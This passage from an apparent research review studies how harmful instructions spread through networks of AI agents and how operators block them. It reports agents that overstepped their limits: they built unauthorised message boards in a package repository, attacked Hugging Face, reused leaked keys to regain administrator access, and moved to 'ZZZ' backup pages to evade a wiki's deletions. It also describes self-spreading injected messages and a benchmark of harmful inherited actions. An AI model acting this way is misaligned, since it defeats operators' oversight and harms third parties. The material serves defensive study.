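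A separate experiment replaced the private meeting with a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A clean agent read a feed whose latest post carried the message. If the agent became infected, the experimenters erased its conversation, moved the site forward two hours and let it post. Some posts infected their first reader, but none of those readers' own posts infected anyone else, even when agents had empty instruction files. The agents picked up the philosophical tone of the surrounding posts and diluted the message when they rewrote it. Another version used an ordinary script to overwrite the instruction file, so the agent didn't have to copy anything faithfully. It spread one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4 and not at all with Haiku.

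### How a message changes as agents relay it

The ideologies often changed as they passed along the chains, whereas epidemic models usually assume that every node receives the same thing. Papadopoulos and colleagues let any message that could still spread continue for up to ten hops, then questioned the infected agents to see whether they held the original view. With some messages, the views faded while the infection rate stayed as high as before. For example, a call for AI rights became a general promise to treat other minds as real, and a claim about American dominance became a remark about dependence on a particular type of computer.

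One cause was that agents merged the message with the helpful character described in their default instructions. The other was that each agent retold the message in its own words and tended to make it more acceptable. Ideologies taken straight from the coding team did poorly under these conditions. AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first recipient, and the whale message lasted only a few hops. AI welfare, Chinese dominance and US dominance lasted ten hops, but left only weak traces of the original views.

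Messages kept their content better when they included a request to copy them exactly. All four action messages had this request, and all survived runs of 20 hops. In these runs, the experimenters erased every file except the instruction file so they could compare versions by the share of six-word sequences that also occurred in the original. The file-deletion message and one that altered a version-control program produced changed copies, but these soon disappeared. Copies of the advertisement split into two groups, one that stayed fairly close to the original and one that no longer resembled it. Only part of the installation message survived.

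Some of the altered versions may have been more infectious than the original. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the versions found at hop 20 in 50 new meetings each, and some versions of the advertisement and the installation message infected agents more often than the original did. The successful changes included gentler wording and a growing list of agents that had endorsed the message. With 50 meetings each, two equally infectious versions could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance, so the size of any improvement is uncertain. The chain also selects for infectiousness, because only infected agents go on to the next hop.

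These changes create problems for filters that look for known text. Many of the optimised messages shared a vocabulary of resonance, continuity and machine consciousness. When the researchers removed these themes, harmful ideologies spread less well on average, but some rewritten messages still spread, and one spread better than before. A filter therefore could not rely on this vocabulary and would have to recognise what the reader is being asked to do.

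### A warning in the system prompt

Another defense is to give the receiving agents a short warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the default instruction file, telling agents that some ideas try to spread themselves and that they should refuse any message that asks them both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. They used the first version they generated, without refining it. In the chain, none of the action messages spread among agents with this warning.

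The researchers then tried to defeat the warning. For each action message, they ran 15 generations of optimisation against warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, more than 150 candidates in total. The program that rewrote the messages could read the conversations in which earlier candidates had failed. No message got past the first recipient, though in a few cases the recipient performed the action but refused to pass the message on. Warned agents also often persuaded infected partners to rewrite their instruction files, one of the few observations of recovery in these experiments.

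The warning probably works so well because every successful message contained an explicit request to spread it. Messages with only an implicit request tended to die out when agents stopped relaying them. The warning might be less effective against a jailbreak that makes a model ignore its system prompt, a possibility Papadopoulos and colleagues do not rule out. They also cite an experiment in which specially chosen words in harmless conversations shifted other agents' preferences, with no request that a warned agent could recognise.

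Making agents immune in this way can also block useful instructions. Taken literally, the warning would forbid an agent to install an urgent security update and tell other agents to do the same. It also covers only content that asks to be passed on, but a coordinator may pass on a false claim or a dangerous plan that makes no such request, as a normal part of its job.

### Inheriting unsafe work

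Wu and colleagues tested such a case with their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20. Its 20 scenarios cover tasks such as issuing refunds, handling patient data and releasing software. In each, an agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that causes a specific harm and a fourth that completes the task safely. Inspecting the situation reveals a fact that shows policy forbids the harmful action.

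Each model faced every scenario under three conditions: a legitimate task, a direct request to do the harmful thing, and a history in which earlier work had already led to the harmful action. The history ended with an unexecuted call to the harmful tool, and the only new message was "Continue". A protected log recorded whether the model then caused the harm itself. The table gives the results for the four models that accepted the unexecuted call in its original format.

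| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Models that mostly refused a harmful request often completed the same action when it looked like work in progress. DeepSeek's behavior changed from harmless to harmful in nine scenarios and from harmful to harmless in none, which is unlikely to be chance. Qwen's behavior changed in one direction in two scenarios and in the other direction in one, which is too few to conclude much. Each model ran each scenario only once per condition.

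The unfinished action seems to matter more than the amount of history. When Wu and colleagues cut the history to roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters of its length, DeepSeek caused no harm, compared with harm in 85% of cases with the full history. GLM-5.3-flash caused harm in six of the 22 shortened cases that still contained a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 that broke off during reasoning or text. Removing unfinished actions when one agent hands work to another might therefore be an easy precaution, though the study did not test it.

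The experiment ended with the recipient, so the 40% to 95% figures are not transmission probabilities. Suppose every agent that caused harm also passed the plan on, and 40% of recipients followed it. The reproduction number would be 0.8 if each agent passed the plan to two others and 1.2 if to three others. The benchmark provides no data for choosing between these values.

The exposure was also artificial. Wu and colleagues placed the history directly in the recipient's own record as earlier work, whereas a payroll worker would read a colleague's message and could doubt its source. A Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals wrote every history. The remaining cases don't measure recovery either, because DeepSeek never completed a task safely with the shortened histories. It ran out of time in 22 of 60 cases and left the other 38 unresolved.

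### One source or several

In both experiments, exposure to a single source, either an infected agent or an inherited history, led to adoption in a large share of cases. When instructions are explicit and models are susceptible, operators should therefore plan for simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough. Neither experiment varied the number of affected agents delivering the same message, so the results do not show how much a second or third source would increase adoption.

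In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues varied social support, but for harmless choices. They repeated surveys in which people had chosen among energy policies or messaging apps, or declined them all. The surveys listed each option's features and the share of friends who supported or used it, from 1% to 98%. In the March 2025 version of the study, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both old models, answered in the role of each human participant.

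The analysis assumes that an option's appeal rises in a straight line with the share of friends who have adopted it. If u is its appeal without any friends, u₀ is the appeal of declining, and β is the weight of social support, then the adoption threshold is the share

θ = (u₀ − u)/β.

A larger β means a lower threshold. In the policy survey, social support accounted for 51% of total feature importance for GPT-3.5 and 32% for Gemini, compared with 13% for people. In simulations on recorded human networks with a random 1% of nodes as seeds, replacing a fifth of the people with GPT agents multiplied support for policies by 1.14 and adoption of apps by 2.22.

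Because this threshold is a share of neighbours, the same agent may need one adopting neighbour or several, depending on how many neighbours it has. With a threshold of 10%, an agent with four neighbours adopts after one of them has, which is simple contagion, while a hub with 100 neighbours needs ten. If agents weigh a harmful claim like this, hubs will be harder to infect early on than the standard epidemic formula assumes. But an instruction in a shared file doesn't show an agent what share of its neighbours have adopted it, and an agent that obeys the first copy it reads doesn't need to see another. The survey also could not test whether agents pass outputs on, because they only made hypothetical choices and the spread was simulated.

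The table sets out which parts of transmission each experiment covered.

| Experiment | Adoption | Relay | Recovery | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding team (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Measured from memory files | Partly, through the layout with one intermediary | Not measured | Three models never adopted AI supremacy |
| Chain of agents (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Measured from files, actions and questions | Measured over as many as 20 hops | Seen when warned agents persuaded infected ones | Warning stopped all four action messages |
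| Imitation social network (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Some first readers infected | Failed at the second reader, except with a script | Not measured | Warning not tested |
| RogueHandoff-20 (Wu and colleagues) | Executed harm only, 40–95% in the main tests | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested |
| Choice surveys (Hitz, Feng and colleagues) | Hypothetical choices | Simulated only | Not measured | Not tested |

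## Experiments that block or repair selected agents and channels

An operator who knows how readily agents adopt and pass on a harmful output still has to decide where to intervene. Four studies from 2026 act on part of an agent network but choose their targets differently. Their methods predict which agent will go wrong, test how much a group relies on each channel, trace a failure to its source, or stop every agent downstream of it. A fifth study, from 2025, hardened every agent in a team and measured how much cooperation the team lost.

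### Predicting which agent will go wrong

*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the riskiest agent before the agents have exchanged anything. Groups of three to seven agents discuss questions on general knowledge, competition mathematics and medicine for three rounds. The harmful output is a wrong answer that other agents adopt.

A trained model compares each agent's role description with the question and estimates π_i, the probability that agent i would go wrong by itself. For each edge, it also estimates t_ji, the probability that an error by agent j spreads to agent i. The agent's total risk is then

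h_i = 1 − (1 − π_i) × ∏ (1 − t_ji h_j),

where the product runs over every agent j that sends output to agent i. An agent stays right only if it makes no error of its own and picks up none from others. Since agents can influence each other in both directions, the method starts from the individual risks and recalculates the totals until they settle, which takes about three steps. Like the standard epidemic models, the formula assumes a simple contagion in which each source acts independently.

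The method predicted fairly well which agents would go wrong. Given one agent that went wrong and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one that went wrong 84.6% of the time on average. Its edge estimates use the sender's out-degree and the receiver's in-degree. Without this information, the figure for GPT-3.5 fell from 84.8% to 72.1%, so degree helps to predict which agents will go wrong.

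However, the agent most likely to be wrong may not be the best one to block. Suppose agent A has an individual risk of 0.5 and sends its output to B and C, whose individual risks are 0.4 and 0.1. If errors cross each edge 80% of the time, the total risks are 0.5 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.46 for C. The method would select B, but blocking B would not lower C's risk, because C would still receive A's output. Blocking A would lower B's risk to 0.4 and C's to 0.1.

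### Silencing an agent or giving it a new role

Lin and colleagues tried two treatments on the riskiest agents, treating only one agent by default. The first, which they call pruning, deletes the agent's outgoing edges so that it can't send messages to other agents. The second keeps the edges but tells the agent to act as a cautious fact-checker, admit uncertainty and correct any errors it sees.

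Across four language models and three sets of questions, average accuracy was 63.6% with pruning and 67.6% with the cautious role. The cautious role did better than pruning in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 1.4 to 6.5 percentage points. GUARDIAN, an existing defence that monitors agents' interactions and removes suspicious agents, reached 63.5%.

Lin and colleagues say the cautious role did better because a group loses useful information when one of its members falls silent. Another possible explanation is that the new role corrected a fault the experimenters had planted, since they created risky agents by writing role descriptions with the wrong expertise, a bias in how to decide, or irrelevant sentences. An operator can't count on a new role to correct a fault that comes from elsewhere. In the payroll team, worker 2 had the same role as its colleagues until it opened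 the attacker's page, so a ranking based on roles wouldn't have singled it out.

The results also don't include an untreated group, so they don't show how many errors either treatment prevented. The experimenters didn't try treating a random agent either, which might have worked reasonably well because errors were common. Of the three agents with the highest predicted risk in each group, 78% went wrong, or an average of at least 2.3 wrong agents per group. A random choice from a group of five would therefore have found a wrong agent at least 47% of the time, compared with 84% for the top-ranked agent. The top-ranked agent also made up only about 41% of the agents that went wrong, so treating one agent per group left most of them untreated.

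### Finding the channels that matter

An operator can also leave every agent in place and protect individual channels, as Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) propose in *MESA*. They tested networks of five to seven agents and four to 22 directed channels. Their main example is a team of five customer-service agents that decides on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. Each agent sees only the records its role requires.

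To measure how much each channel matters, the researchers had a language model replace the messages on one channel with plausible but false information. The rest of the team carried on as normal, and the researchers counted how many correct decisions became wrong. The most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

The MESA ranking is meant to identify these channels without using attack results. For each channel, the operator runs ordinary tasks with the channel removed, then again with its messages replaced by empty filler, and records how far accuracy falls each time. MESA combines these two measurements with six measures of the channel's place in the graph. It converts most of these eight measures to ranks between 0 and 1 and takes a simple average. For the payroll team's 17 channels and 20 sample tasks, the removal and replacement tests would take 680 extra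 runs.

Three of the six graph measures depend on degree, and in all three a higher degree lowers the channel's score. Li and colleagues reason that well-connected agents have more chances to compare information from different sources. Removing high-degree agents relies on the opposite assumption, but each assumption can hold for a different kind of output. A hub that obeys a self-spreading instruction can pass it to many others, whereas a hub that receives one false fact may also receive several messages that contradict it. The two approaches also measure different harms, since a single corrupted channel can change a team's final decision without affecting many agents.

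The table shows what share of the successful attacks entered through the channels that each method selected in the customer-service team.

| Method | Budget of 10% | Budget of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| Graph measures only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Random choice | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The graph measures alone did little better than chance, so nearly all of the improvement came from testing how the team used each channel. The best possible ranking, based on the attack results, would have covered 39.6% of attacks at the lower budget. Budgets round up to whole channels, so a 10% budget meant one or two channels in these small networks, or about 16% of the total on average, which is why random choice covered more than 10% of attacks.

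The ranking was much less useful when agents shared the same information. In a software team where every agent received the full specification, MESA covered only 1.2 percentage points more than random choice at both budgets. In two random networks of seven agents, its correlation with actual attack success averaged 0.19, and most individual correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

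### Filtering a fifth of the channels

Li and colleagues then placed a filter on the selected channels. The filter checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports the claims in a message. If not, it substitutes a neutral placeholder, and the task continues from there. The table gives the results for the customer-service team.

| Channels with a filter | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack | Calls to the filter |
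|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| Top 40% by MESA | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Filtering the top fifth of channels prevented almost as many attacks as filtering all of them, with less than a quarter of the calls. But even filtering every channel stopped only about a third of the attacks. Beyond the first fifth, the operator would gain more from improving the filter than from covering more channels.

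The results also suggest that false alarms do more damage on the channels most valuable to protect, because the team depends on those channels. The filter wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless messages wherever it was placed, but accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower with filters on the MESA channels than on random ones. The size of MESA's advantage in preventing attacks is uncertain because the test covered only ten combinations of model and network. The 95% confidence intervals run from 21% to 44% for MESA and from almost 0% to 29% for random placement.

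An attacker who knows the ranking can also use it to choose targets. In one test on sparse networks, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. Attackers who targeted the top-ranked channels succeeded 9.2% of the time. Those who also knew which two channels the defender had protected targeted the next three and succeeded 58.3% of the time. When the defender instead drew two channels at random from the top four before each run, the first success rate rose to 12.8% and the second fell to 47.8%.

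The most damaging channels ran between internal agents, and most outsiders could not reach them. When Li and colleagues allowed attacks only on channels that an outsider could plausibly influence, protecting the top-ranked channel cut the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub-shaped network and from 5% to 3% in the chain. The rate didn't change in the hybrid, ring and fully connected networks.

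### Repairing the source

Predictions and filters will miss some attacks, so an operator may need to clean up after the harmful output has spread. *PropGuard* does this in five steps:

1. It records what each agent read, remembered, received from tools and wrote in every round. Each agent in each round becomes a separate node, so the graph shows when something happened as well as where.
2. A scoring model rates how suspicious each response looks and selects the three most suspicious nodes as starting points.
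3. A language model trained for this search explores outwards from each starting point, adding one neighbouring node at a time until it decides to stop.
4. Another language model examines the collected nodes and marks the harmful ones. A harmful node counts as a source if no other harmful node leads into it.
5. The system repairs each source, for example by cleaning its memory or repeating a tool call, and then reruns everything that depended on it.

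The experiments used agents running GPT-4o-mini, an old model, in chains, trees, stars and random networks. In the random network, the researchers also replaced parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Each cell in the table shows the share of agents that the attack compromised, followed by the share of tasks on which the defence succeeded.

| Method | Prompt injection | Attack through a tool | Attack through memory |
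|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.3% / 55.0% | 48.3% / 51.7% | 45.7% / 53.3% |
| Random search, then repair | 38.0% / 63.3% | 32.7% / 70.0% | 34.3% / 68.3% |
| Trained search, then pruning | 22.7% / 76.7% | 10.3% / 86.7% | 11.3% / 85.0% |
| Trained search, then repair | 18.3% / 83.3% | 7.3% / 96.7% | 7.7% / 93.3% |

Finding the right targets mattered more here than choosing between pruning and repair. When the system searched at random, about a third of the agents remained compromised, even though it repaired whatever it found. Under the trained search, repair gave a task success rate 7 to 10 percentage points higher than pruning did.

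The search can also recover from a poor start. In one example, three of eight agents had poisoned memories, and the search started from three honest agents that the attackers had influenced. It still found all three attackers, but it also wrongly treated one honest agent as a source.

Acting on the wrong target may be worse than doing nothing. AgentXposed, a rival defence, removes any agent it judges malicious. On common-sense questions in the random network, the share of compromised agents was 59.7% with this defence and 44.7% with none. This may be because removing an honest agent gives the attackers a larger share of the discussion. With three attackers among eight agents, for example, removing one honest agent raises their share from 38% to 43%.

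Repair keeps every agent in the team, but it can mean rerunning most of the team's work. In another of the paper's examples, three of eight agents were attackers and one of them wrote to all the others, so every answer after the first round depended on an attacker. Over three rounds the team would produce 24 answers, and only the five honest ones from the first round could be kept. A rerun also can't undo actions outside the team, so it wouldn't retrieve the payroll firm's staff list if worker 2 had already uploaded it.

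*PropGuard* measures how often tasks succeed under attack. It doesn't report how often the method repairs agents when there is no attack, so the effect of these repairs on ordinary work is unknown.

### Stopping everything downstream

*Recursive Governance* takes a more cautious approach and quarantines every agent that depends on a failed one, directly or through other agents. The operator can identify these agents without a search, from a map of which agents use which others' output. The paper proves that, when the map has no loops, this rule stops exactly the agents downstream of the failure.

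In the simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution, the failed agent directs trade execution. It sends output to an agent that monitors position limits and another that calculates exposure to trading partners. The limit monitor sends output to a data retriever and an agent that raises an alert when someone breaches a limit. The exposure calculator sends output to a reference lookup, and the alert agent sends output to a report formatter. The rule therefore stops these six agents, all of which had passed their own tests.

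The quarantine stops six agents, and how many of them are healthy depends on how easily the failure spreads. If each edge carries the failure with probability 0.3, the expected number of affected agents is 2 × 0.3 for those one step away, 3 × 0.09 for those two steps away and 0.027 for the formatter, or about 0.9 in total. About five of the six are then healthy. At a probability of 0.9, about five are affected, so the quarantine stops only about one healthy agent.

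The lost work may include safety checks. In this example, the rule switches off the limit monitor and the breach alerts just when the trading agent has failed. An operator could keep the agents that do these checks running on trading records from another source.

The number of agents stopped also depends on where the failure starts. A failure in one of the other three agents at the top of the map would stop three or four others, and the average over all 17 agents is about 1.5. These numbers are low because work flows in one direction and no agent supplies more than two others. *Recursive Governance* removes loops by treating each round of work as a separate node, but in the payroll team a failure would still stop the whole team within two rounds.

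The simulation used no language models and measured neither the harm prevented nor the work lost. Its monitoring system flagged the failed agent and all six of its dependants for unusual reasoning. However, the researchers had added unusual reasoning to exactly those seven agents, so the result shows only that the monitor can detect it.

### What hardening costs in cooperation

A defence that keeps agents running may still make them less useful by making them suspicious. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in the simulated chemical laboratory with seven agents, where giving agents false memories of refusing a malicious request had reduced explosions. The paper compared these memories with safety instructions in the system prompt.

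To test security, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one randomly chosen agent and checked whether the simulated laboratory exploded. They ran 36 simulations of each defence with each of five OpenAI models, all now old. To test cooperation, they gave agents a realistic message history and then sent them unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Defence given to every agent | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
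|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and resist the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented explosions about as well as the memories did, but they made agents reject far more harmless requests. This drop in acceptance was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, from 91.7% to 26.1% with the first instruction and 16.7% with the second. That model had no explosions in 36 runs with either instruction, compared with seven without a defence. For GPT-3.5, the instructions reduced cooperation and made explosions more common.

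Hardening fewer agents would reduce the loss. If only two of the seven agents were told to be wary and the other five behaved as before, average acceptance would be about 77% instead of 52%. Peigné and colleagues gave each defence to all seven agents, so they did not measure how much protection two hardened agents would provide. They also never sent the malicious instruction first to the laboratory manager, the agent an operator might most want to protect, because it has authority over the others.

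### Comparison with degree and dominating sets

None of the five studies tests high-degree removal or a dominating set as a way to choose targets. Li and colleagues come closest, with a random baseline and a ranking based only on graph measures, but that ranking combines degree with other properties and treats high degree as protective. *PropGuard* compares its search with a random one. That comparison tests where to look for the source of an attack, but it provides little evidence about which agents to protect in advance. The other three studies have neither a random nor a degree-based baseline.

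Adding these baselines to the same experiments might have revealed little, because different rules often choose the same agents in a small network. In a star of five agents, the hub has the highest degree and is by itself the smallest dominating set. In a fully connected network, either rule could choose any agent. In a chain of five, the second and fourth agents form one of the smallest dominating sets. High-degree removal could easily choose the same two, since the three middle agents tie for the highest degree.

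The 17-agent map in *Recursive Governance* is large enough for a rough comparison of rules for choosing which agents to remove. It contains 26 pairs of agents in which a failure of the first could reach the second. The table shows how many of these pairs remain after an operator removes three agents chosen by each rule.

| How the operator chooses three agents | Pairs remaining out of 26 |
|---|---|
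| At random | 15.8 on average |
| Most agents downstream | 12 |
| Highest degree | 9 or 11, depending on how the operator breaks ties |
| Smallest dominating set, highest degree first | 9 |

Choosing the agents with the most others downstream does worse than choosing by degree, because it selects agents at the top of the map, which can start an outbreak but never relay one. Removing the dominating set does at least as well as removing high-degree agents, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Four agents tie for the highest degree, and the dominating set consists of three of them, so high-degree removal would give the same result if the tie were broken in favour of those three.

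A better test needs a network where the rules select clearly different agents, such as one with a dense core of hubs and several separate groups around it. Running such a test with live agents could take a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues' experiments used about 240,000 task runs and 8,100 hours of GPU time, even though none of their networks had more than seven agents.

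## Observations of deployed agents and the channels between them

In the experiments on blocking, the researchers built the network and knew every channel in it, but an operator of deployed agents has to find the channels first. Two incidents in 2026, an audit of test environments, and a set of attacks that Microsoft staged on its own platform provide evidence on how hard this is. In both incidents, the agents communicated through services that people had set up for other purposes.

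### A package repository that became a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those 1,200 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

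The board was inside Artifactory, a repository from which agents could install software packages. The agents involved had no intended links to each other, but they could all reach the repository. A map of their connections would have shown it as the hub, but only if the map included shared stores.

OpenAI had evidence of this channel well before the attack. According to its technical report, the first board message dates from 12 May, during a training run, and an internal team saw board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents that were using the repository as a board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company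 missed or failed to act on.

The first attempt at containment failed within days. Heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The company then closed the weaknesses it had found and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages but left agents with a shared hub. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the earliest runs that METR examined, agents were communicating through a different feature of the new copy.

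On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluations and disabled 311 repositories within Artifactory that agents had used for the board. It then blocked the research environment's access to all of Artifactory and later removed the service. One node on a network map may therefore contain hundreds of places to write, and blocking them one at a time is likely to miss some. Removing the service was more thorough, but it took away the agents' normal source of software packages.

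Earlier action could have made a large difference. About 54 hours passed between the first message on the main board and the discovery on 11 July that drew hundreds of agents into the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this assessment in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked.

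Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July. This protected the target but left the board running. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the agents that wrote the material would not have prevented this, because the material was still in the repository.

### How the agents found one another

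The main board began when one agent, having noticed traces of other agents' activity in the repository, concluded that its own task was impossible and left a note there asking for ideas. Other agents found the note while exploring the repository, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that wrote the note did not know that others had started a smaller board elsewhere in the repository several hours earlier.

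Agents also communicated through an outside file host, datasets on Hugging Face and other parts of the repository. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the repository, and METR found only a small minority of relevant traffic outside it. Blocking the main board would have cut most of the traffic at that moment, but the agents already had other channels to move to and quickly invented more. For example, two agents independently came up with personal mailboxes about five hours apart.

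It is less clear why so many agents thought of communicating this way. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the behaviour. The company thinks this probably made them more likely to think of a board in July. METR did not investigate the training. If OpenAI is right, the agents' tendency to improvise channels remained after the repository was erased. That tendency could also have been widespread, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model.

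OpenAI's data suggest that withdrawing unsolved tasks, or limiting the time agents could spend on them, might have kept many agents from looking for a channel. Neither measure requires a map. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had a larger allowance for reasoning.

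### Coordinators changed within days

Some agents also became hubs on the board. About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer began assigning work to others. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

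An operator who ranked agents by the assignments they sent on 9 July would have blocked this newcomer first, but it was not a main coordinator of the Hugging Face attack. The founder had asked for login credentials, a second agent found some, and a third became an important coordinator on 11 July after a technical breakthrough. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Blocking the leading coordinator early might have disrupted other projects without preventing the attack.

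At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents that METR's AI tools had rated as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon after, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. This resembles high-degree removal, but the drop may have had other causes, since many ordinary agents stopped too and the attack had not produced the information the agents were seeking. METR suspects that an external process ended the runs but does not know why. By 13 July, another agent was coordinating much of the remaining work.

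Measuring degree on such a board is difficult. Only about 39% of the messages that METR could categorise by content were addressed to a particular agent, and any agent on the board could read the rest. A record of senders and addressees would miss many readers, so METR had to search the agents' transcripts to trace who had read what. Names were not fully reliable either, because any agent could post under any name. After a case of accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages had been signed by the end of 13 July.

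### Deleting pages on a public wiki

The repository belonged to OpenAI, but in the DSEWiki episode agents used a German-language wiki for programmers that someone else ran. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the wiki's revision history that identified about 18,000 posts by agents describing themselves as OpenAI systems. They also note that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board.

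Reuters reported a lower count on 4 September 2026, as summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026). In that account, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Both counts may describe the same activity, because posts and edits are different units and the lower figure is only a minimum. According to the server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses.

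The activity took place in May. In June, the site's administrator began deleting the unusual pages in alphabetical order, and agents responded by making backup pages. On 19 June, one agent wrote that the deletions appeared to be alphabetical and told readers where to look if the current page disappeared. The backup page's name began with "ZZZ", which put it near the end of the list. The predictable order gave the agents time to move. Suspending all edits at once would have given them less warning, but it would also have shut out human contributors.

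The obvious step was to block the wiki, which either its administrator or OpenAI could have done. The administrator could see the pages but could not control the agents. OpenAI could have cut off the agents' access to the site, but according to 极客公园 the company learned of the episode only weeks before the Reuters report. The wiki was therefore probably missing from any map of the agents' channels that OpenAI had in May.

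Nobody has established how the agents all came to use the same wiki. Wu and colleagues list several possibilities, and each would call for a different response. If the agents learned the location through an undiscovered channel inside OpenAI's systems, blocking the wiki would leave that channel open. If something in their shared task materials led them there, OpenAI could change the materials. If they found the site independently or through public information, they could find another the same way, so generally limiting where agents can write would help more than blocking one site.

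### Which separate runs could exchange data

Wu and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's private systems, so they looked for similar channels in publicly available ones. They audited 14 set-ups for evaluating agents, from 15 code repositories, covering tasks such as programming, web browsing and business services. They read the source code and documentation, and ran five small tests of whether data could cross from one run to another. The table gives the six cases they single out. Several use Docker, which runs software in separate environments, called containers, on the same machine.

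| Set-up | Could separate runs exchange data? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent, with its default Docker settings | Yes, over a shared network | Three new test messages arrived intact |
| Harbor, a system for running agent tests, with Docker | Not by the direct route tested | The attempt to read from the other container timed out |
| SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, during scoring | Yes, one attempt could overwrite another's files | The overwrite worked in a test |
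| WebArena, a set of web tasks, run through BrowserGym and AgentLab | Possibly, through shared accounts and web applications | Source code only |
| Inspect, an evaluation tool, with its generated Docker settings | No, the network is switched off | Source code only |
| τ-bench, retail customer-service tasks | No, each trial gets its own data | Two trials loaded independent copies |

Running agents in separate containers therefore does not guarantee that they are isolated from each other. For mini-SWE-agent, the obvious channel to block was the default network, and switching it off stopped the transfer while programs inside the container kept working. Blocking the network is simpler than choosing agents to remove because it cuts the unintended links between all runs at once. An agent that needs to download software would still need another source, which could become the next shared channel.

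The web tasks have a less obvious problem, because text that an agent leaves in a shared application may still be there for other agents to read long after its run has ended. Running tasks one at a time reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it unless someone resets the application between them. A benchmark's name also doesn't reliably show which channels are present, since different groups run the same benchmark on different systems.

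The audit tested whether channels between agents were available, not how agents would use them. In the mini-SWE-agent test, the researchers supplied the address of the other container and used no language model, so the result shows that a channel is available but not that an agent would find or use it. RogueHandoff-20 tested what agents do with unsafe work after they receive it, so neither experiment covered the whole path from one agent to the next.

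### A platform with known channels

Knowing in advance which channels agents can use is not enough to contain an outbreak. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human user. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had weeks of conversation history. They could post on a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and look each other up in a directory. The platform limited how often agents could post and how many tools they could use.

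In one test, the attacker sent a single message that asked an agent to disclose private data and forward the request. All six agents in the test group received it and complied. The message then returned to the first agent and continued to circulate for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits, after making over 100 calls to language models.

Each agent forwarded the message to one other agent, so blocking any of the six at the right moment might have broken the chain. But the agents chose their own recipients from the directory, and no one could have known the route beforehand. A sender might also have picked another agent if its first choice was unavailable. The directory and the direct-message service were more predictable places to intervene, because every step depended on them. The action limits did not depend on knowing the route, but they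 worked only after all six agents had disclosed data.

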